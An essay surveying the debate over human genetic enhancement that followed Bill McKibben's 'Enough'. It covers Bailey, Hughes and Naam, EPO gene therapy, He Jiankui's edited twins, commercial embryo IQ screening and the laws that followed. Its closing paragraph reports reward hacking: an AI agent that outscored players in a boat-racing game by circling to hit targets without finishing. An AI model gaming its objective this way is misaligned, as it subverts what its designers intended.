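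Bailey gives the better account of why people deserve equal rights. But McKibben was predicting what people would believe, and Bailey's account doesn't settle that. Slaveholders defended slavery with false claims of biological inferiority. If some families became much more capable than others, people who wanted to deny rights to the rest could use true claims, which might be harder to fight.

Bailey's second answer is that the price of enhancement will fall. He points out that McKibben worries both that only the rich will have it and that everyone will, and he thinks the second outcome is more likely. Inequality would then shrink, because parents could give their children the genes for good health and intelligence that other children get by luck.

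McKibben's two fears are compatible, because the rich could get enhancements first and everyone else later. The delay also matters more for germline engineering than for most products. A family can wait ten years for a cheap telephone, but a child conceived ten years before genetic enhancement becomes cheap can never have it in inherited form. Lower prices would help her children, but she will compete for jobs with people who have the enhancement. Drugs and other treatments for adults would not have this problem.

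Hughes shares much of McKibben's worry about inequality. When Cascio asked whether enhancement technologies might concentrate wealth and power, Hughes replied "Yes, absolutely". The rich could buy better minds and use them to earn more wealth, a loop he thinks would be more dangerous than unequal access to the internet. He wants to prevent a "posthuman" aristocracy by making enhancement available as widely as possible. He also rejects Bailey's politics, calling libertarian individualism "completely self-defeating for the human enhancement movement". He says someone who takes a pill to become cleverer still needs good schools, a free press, and a drug regulator to check that the pill won't cause dementia in five years.

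Hughes's main example is HIV drugs. Patients in rich countries paid for the expensive early versions and took the risks. Then developing countries threatened to make the drugs themselves, health campaigners applied pressure, and the cost fell below a dollar a day. Hughes asks whether anyone would have banned the drugs until every patient could afford them. The example works against McKibben, but it gives Bailey little support, because Hughes credits politics as well as the market with lowering the price.

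Hughes proposes universal health insurance for the United States that does not distinguish between therapy and enhancement. It would cover whatever added the most quality-adjusted life years (extra years of life multiplied by their quality) per dollar, and people would pay for the rest themselves. This would favour treatments that prevent disease or slow ageing. It might do much less for intelligence, since a clever child who becomes cleverer may gain little by a measure designed for health. Yet Hughes fears unequal access to intelligence most, so he would need some other reason to subsidise enhancing it.

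Bailey objects that Hughes redistributes wealth without asking how people create it. He also notes that Hughes concedes early use by the rich is "probably still good for the rest of us in the long term", because it leads to cheaper and better technology. The concession narrows their disagreement, but it also leaves Hughes open to McKibben's criticism. If Hughes would allow enhancement before universal access exists, he needs to say what happens in a country that never provides it. By his own account, the United States had debated universal health care for about a century without adopting it.

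Transhumanists had acknowledged this problem before *Enough*. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) quotes the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, in which the association said that only the richest might at first be able to afford greater intelligence and could then use it to grow richer still. The association thought a ban would be misguided. It advised that a society that found the inequality unacceptable should tax and redistribute, and could cover genetic enhancements through social security.

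### The split among transhumanists

Hughes's side was the larger one within the movement, at least by his own count. He surveyed the association's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012) reports that those on the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives combined by two to one. By 2007, 16 percent called themselves "technoprogressive", the name that had replaced "democratic transhumanist". By contrast, in a 2002 poll of the older Extropian group's email list, 56 percent of respondents chose a libertarian or anarchist label.

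Being more numerous did not give the left control. Hughes says its alliance with libertarians held until the financial crisis of 2008. The next year, libertarians and people who expected superhuman machine intelligence to transform the world campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed the left out. Money from the billionaire investor Peter Thiel then helped them dominate the movement. Hughes was a leader of the losing side, so this is a partisan account. Still, McKibben had reason to doubt that wide access would follow just because most enthusiasts favoured it.

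Hughes told Vilaça and colleagues that he was still "pretty happy" with the political agenda of *Citizen Cyborg*, and in 2025 he was defending a left-wing approach to the future on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* But he is less confident about how things will turn out. He said he turned much of his attention from futurism to politics after Donald Trump's election showed him that American democracy was more fragile than he had thought. He also said that technologies for altering minds and values could undermine the idea that every human should have equal rights. In theory, he thought, that could lead to a form of biological slavery, in which those with some characteristics have rights and those with others are property.

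## Naam's survey of the science and what happened afterwards

Ramez Naam relied more on laboratory results and less on political principle than Bailey or Hughes did. *More Than Human: Embracing the Promise of Biological Enhancement* covers gene therapy, memory, ageing, reproduction and implants that connect brains to computers. On his website, Naam highlights some of the book's animal experiments, including worms whose lifespan doubled after a change to one gene, mice that learned five times as fast as normal, and an owl monkey that moved a robot arm 600 miles away by thinking about it. The mice came from research on Alzheimer's disease and the monkey from work on paralysis, and Naam argues that scientists looking for cures keep finding enhancements by accident.

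Naam writes that "scientists cannot draw a clear line between healing and enhancing". He concludes that banning research into enhancement would also stop research that helps the sick.

### Extra genes for red blood cells

Naam's first chapter shows how he moves from healing to enhancing. Ashanti DeSilva was born without a working copy of a gene her immune system needed. In September 1990, when she was four, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health treated some of her blood cells with a disabled virus carrying the gene and returned them to her body. Within six months her count of infection-fighting T cells was normal, and she could later go to school. Naam credits the gene therapy with her survival, but she also kept taking a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so it is hard to tell how much the therapy contributed.

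He then turns to anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. Patients with kidney failure often need three injections a week of EPO, the hormone that makes the body produce these cells. In 1997 Jeffrey Leiden's team at the University of Chicago gave mice and monkeys a virus carrying an extra EPO gene. Red cells rose from 49 to 81 percent of the blood in the mice and from 40 to 70 percent in the monkeys. One injection worked for a year in the mice and twelve weeks in the monkeys. These animals already had two working copies of the gene, so a treatment meant for sick patients pushed them beyond the normal range for their species.

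The experiment shows that one technique can serve both purposes, but it is weak support for enhancement. Blood that thick can cause clots and strokes, and professional cycling was by then suspending riders whose level went above 50 percent. In 2004, the year before Naam's book, two teams reported in the journal *Blood* that some macaques given extra EPO genes had become severely anaemic because their immune systems attacked the hormone, including the EPO their bodies made naturally. A patient with failing kidneys might accept that risk, but a healthy runner would be foolish to. Naam seems to agree, since the political scientist Charles Rubin reports in *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (2006) that Naam said the balance of costs and benefits is quite different for someone who is ill. That difference gives regulators a reason to treat the two uses differently even when the technique is the same.

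The philosophers Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, in *Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement* (2008), also object that a blurred line between therapy and enhancement doesn't show that there is no difference. Nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, but heaps still exist. Lin and Allhoff add that a society can restrict one use of a technology without stopping research on it. Sports ban steroids, for example, but doctors still study and prescribe them. They conclude only that Naam hasn't shown that governments shouldn't restrict enhancement, not that governments should.

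Naam's argument is weaker still against McKibben, who never proposed to ban this kind of research. The EPO injection is somatic, and McKibben wrote in The Christian Century in May 2003 that a germline ban would leave doctors free to use genetic knowledge for other purposes, such as fine-tuning cancer treatment. Events have supported him. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood stem cells. Naam had listed that disease among his hopes for gene therapy, and the treatment arrived while most rich countries forbade germline editing. A germline ban does still deny treatment to the few couples whom only germline repair could help.

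Naam has a better reply to McKibben on reversibility, explaining that inserted genes need not be permanent. If a virus splices them into the chromosomes, dividing cells copy them, but if it leaves them loose in the cell, they break down over weeks or months. An adult could try a genetic enhancement and let it fade, much as some patients take breaks from Prozac. This answers McKibben's worry about being stuck with one's design, but only for people who choose the treatment themselves.

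### "Never to say enough"

The last chapter of Naam's *More Than Human* seems to answer McKibben directly. In a passage quoted in Lisa Bellantoni's 2006 review of the book, Naam argues that if limits define us, people stopped being human when they invented tools and language. He finds humanity in the opposite impulse: "Never to say enough, always to want more". The line doesn't name McKibben, but it clearly echoes his title. A Los Angeles Times review that Naam reprints names McKibben and contrasts the book with *Enough* and Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future*.

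This reply only half works. McKibben used beavers to argue that people differ from other animals because they can hold back, and human history has plenty of both restraint and striving. The long history of either trait also doesn't show what people should do now; people have always fought wars too, as Lin and Allhoff point out.

McKibben praised the book. In an endorsement that Naam prints on his website, he calls it a "reliable and informed cook's tour" of the world people might choose if they decided to fast-forward evolution. He disagrees with "virtually all his enthusiasms" but thinks Naam has made the case "cogently and well". So he was not accusing Naam of getting the science wrong. The warning in *Enough* depended on much of that science being right, since it only mattered if the technologies would eventually work. Kirkus Reviews was less enthusiastic, and told readers not to expect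 a sage analysis of what was feasible soon.

Rubin, who reviewed *More Than Human* and *Citizen Cyborg* together with two other books, disliked Naam's habit of starting with illness. He thinks it gives enhancement the moral credit that belongs to medicine. It also assumes a norm of health, since without one nobody could say that a blind or paralysed person needs help. A society could use the same norm to refuse whatever goes beyond it. This is a good answer to the claim that no line separates treatment from enhancement, but it doesn't show that going beyond the norm is wrong.

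Rubin also complains that neither Naam nor Hughes asks systematically what bad people would do with these inventions. Naam praises the idea of changing one's mood at the touch of a button. Rubin wonders what a pimp would do with an implant that switched sexual desire on and off, or an army with one that induced rage. Such uses would violate Naam's principle that individuals should choose for themselves, but the principle gives little idea of how to prevent them.

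The physicist Richard Jones, who works on nanotechnology, had more sympathy for McKibben. In *Not Enough (Yet)*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he says he was surprised by how much of *Enough* he agreed with, and he finds the posthumanists' creed "very unattractive". But he disagrees with McKibben that the world already has the technology it needs. Drawing on Vaclav Smil's *Enriching the Earth*, Jones says that farming without artificial fertiliser could feed only 40 percent of the world's people on average diets, or 50 percent if everyone ate frugally. With a little over six billion people alive, even the frugal diet would have left about three billion without food. But making the fertiliser burns huge amounts of fossil fuel, and the run-off damages ecosystems. He concludes that a stable, decently fed world needs clean energy, clean water and better medicine, and that nanotechnology should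 help supply them.

Jones is right that present technology was not enough. McKibben concedes this in his later work on climate change. He told Scientific American, in *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, that engineers had cut the price of solar panels by 90 percent in a decade, and in 2025 he published a hopeful book about solar power, *Here Comes the Sun*. Jones's figures are evidence against McKibben's talk of technological saturation, but not against most of his proposed bans, because better panels and fertilisers don't require engineered children or machines that copy themselves.

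### The forecasts and the record

Both sides in 2003 expected the science to move quickly. Cheap genome sequencing arrived well after 2007, the date Craig Venter's forecast implied. In late 2007 sequencing one person's genome still cost about $7 million by the US National Human Genome Research Institute's estimate, and the price reached roughly $1,000 only around 2016. This result favours Bailey. Prices collapsed, as he expects them to for enhancement, and millions of people have taken cheaper tests that read selected parts of their DNA, with little sign that the knowledge has drained their lives of meaning.

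Fewer of the results Naam described in laboratory animals have been repeated in humans. Paralysed people have controlled computers through brain implants, much as he predicted, but no approved gene treatment makes healthy people cleverer or slows their ageing. McKibben expected such treatments too soon, as his opponents did, because he had adopted their timetable. By 2015 Naam was more cautious. In *Enhancing Humans, Advancing Humanity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, he said that preventing disease would be drastically easier than enhancement. Changing one gene can prevent some inherited diseases, whereas raising intelligence or lifespan would mean fine-tuning hundreds.

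That comes close to the line his book had said scientists could not draw. But it separates simple traits from complicated ones, and some enhancements are simple, including the extra EPO gene and, arguably, the first inherited edit.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born the next year. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the edit was meant to give healthy children an unusual resistance to infection. This supports McKibben's prediction that germline engineering would not stop at repair. However, the edits did not reproduce the natural protective variant and may have differed from cell to cell, which supports those who doubted that reliable engineering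 was close. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison, and no arms race among parents followed.

Start-ups have since taken up the idea more openly. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Rob Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If the company succeeds, McKibben will have to defend his ban at its weakest point, against parents who want to spare a child an illness, not buy an advantage.

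### Choosing among embryos

The market that most resembles McKibben's forecast grew out of a technology he accepted. He had endorsed embryo screening for grave disease, and in 2019 he still recommended it to Scientific American as a safe alternative to engineering because "it doesn't let you improve your child". Companies now sell it for something close to improvement. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus Genomics predicts height, body mass index and intelligence, and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Its slogan is "Have your best baby". Its backers include Peter Thiel, whose money Hughes blames for transhumanism's libertarian turn.

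The technology broadcaster Kim Komando (2026) reports the company's claim that its software can detect a difference of 14 IQ points among one couple's embryos. She also reports that fertility doctors and geneticists advise slowing down. For ten embryos, an average gap of 14 points between the highest and lowest predictions would require a genetic score that accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in IQ across a population. About half of the genetic variation lies between siblings, so if a score accounts for a share *R*² of the population's variation, its predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*²/2) points. The highest and lowest of ten predictions are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, which comes to 14 points when *R*² is about 18 percent.

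In a 2018 study of 1.1 million people, James Lee and colleagues produced scores that explained 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive performance. At 10 percent, the gap between the top and bottom embryos would be about 10 points. The parents would gain only half of that, about five points, because their alternative is a random embryo, not the worst one. With five embryos the gain falls to about four points, and it would probably be smaller in practice because these scores are less accurate when comparing siblings. Newer commercial scores may do better, but they fall far short of the twenty points that Bailey imagined.

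So the product is weak, which favours Bailey's view that genes are not a blueprint, but the way companies sell it and parents buy it favours McKibben. John Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, an article in The New Atlantis, accuses start-ups such as Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Brigida D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't. In 2025 Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000, on top of fertility treatment. Parents can feel they are falling behind even if the advantage is mostly imaginary, and the benefit of a few points of IQ depends on how a child ranks against others. Prices may fall, as Naam and Bailey would expect, but fertility treatment has stayed expensive and unpleasant, and that will probably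 limit demand more than the price of the test does.

### What the law did

McKibben expected the United States to legislate after a long public conversation, but Congress acted more quickly and less visibly. In December 2015 it added a clause to the yearly budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which researchers would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has renewed the clause since. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited inherited editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. These prohibitions are a better example of refusal for McKibben's argument than Ming China, although they have not yet been tested against a safe and popular procedure.

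Embryo selection is the harder case for McKibben. No federal law in the United States stops parents from choosing embryos by predicted intelligence. Britain allows clinics to test only for serious conditions, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight for ranking. Naam and Hughes had predicted this kind of evasion. McKibben trusted societies to limit screening to disease, but the United States has not done so. This supports his fear of slippery slopes but weakens his reason for treating screening as the safe alternative.

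### McKibben's return to the subject

McKibben kept talking to transhumanists after the first round of reviews. He and George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and transhumanist, were guests on the 69th episode of the C-Realm Podcast, which covered the ethics of the transhumanist agenda and what it means to stay human in an engineered age. For most of the following decade, though, McKibben worked on climate change.

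McKibben returned to the argument in *Falter* (2019), a book mainly about the climate that also treats genetic engineering and artificial intelligence as threats to what he calls the human game. In Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"*, he traces the chapters on these technologies to *Enough* and says that CRISPR, the gene-editing tool used on the Chinese twins, had made a distant worry immediate. He calls their birth a step towards "turning people into technology".

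McKibben's view of libertarians changed more than his view of genetic engineering. In his 2003 exchange with Bailey, he said he had long admired their consistency and was sure they would come to oppose germline engineering as an attack on individual freedom. By 2019 he was blaming a "sense of libertarian entitlement" for both climate change and the new technologies. He told Sierra that the world's most powerful people had convinced themselves they could make such changes "without asking the rest of us". That complaint fits a scientist who edits embryos in secret better than it fits Bailey, who wanted each family to decide. But it reflects the same disagreement about who should have a say, on which neither man had changed his position.

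The critics left much unsaid about artificial intelligence. In his review in Reason, Bailey lists robotics among the technologies McKibben wants to stop, but argues almost entirely about genes and lifespan. He never addresses McKibben's question of what people are being enhanced for if machines will soon outdo them anyway. That question remains relevant, since machines have improved far faster than people. McKibben raised it again in 2019, telling Scientific American that even if AI works as intended, it will supplant human beings "as the measure of meaning in the world".

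Naam discussed AI, but only its dangers. Asked in 2015 whether superintelligent machines threatened humanity, Naam said no, because "software almost never does anything well by accident" and because nobody develops a really capable system in isolation. Since then, AI agents have many times done well in ways nobody intended, by exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that outscored human players by circling to hit the same targets, without finishing the race.
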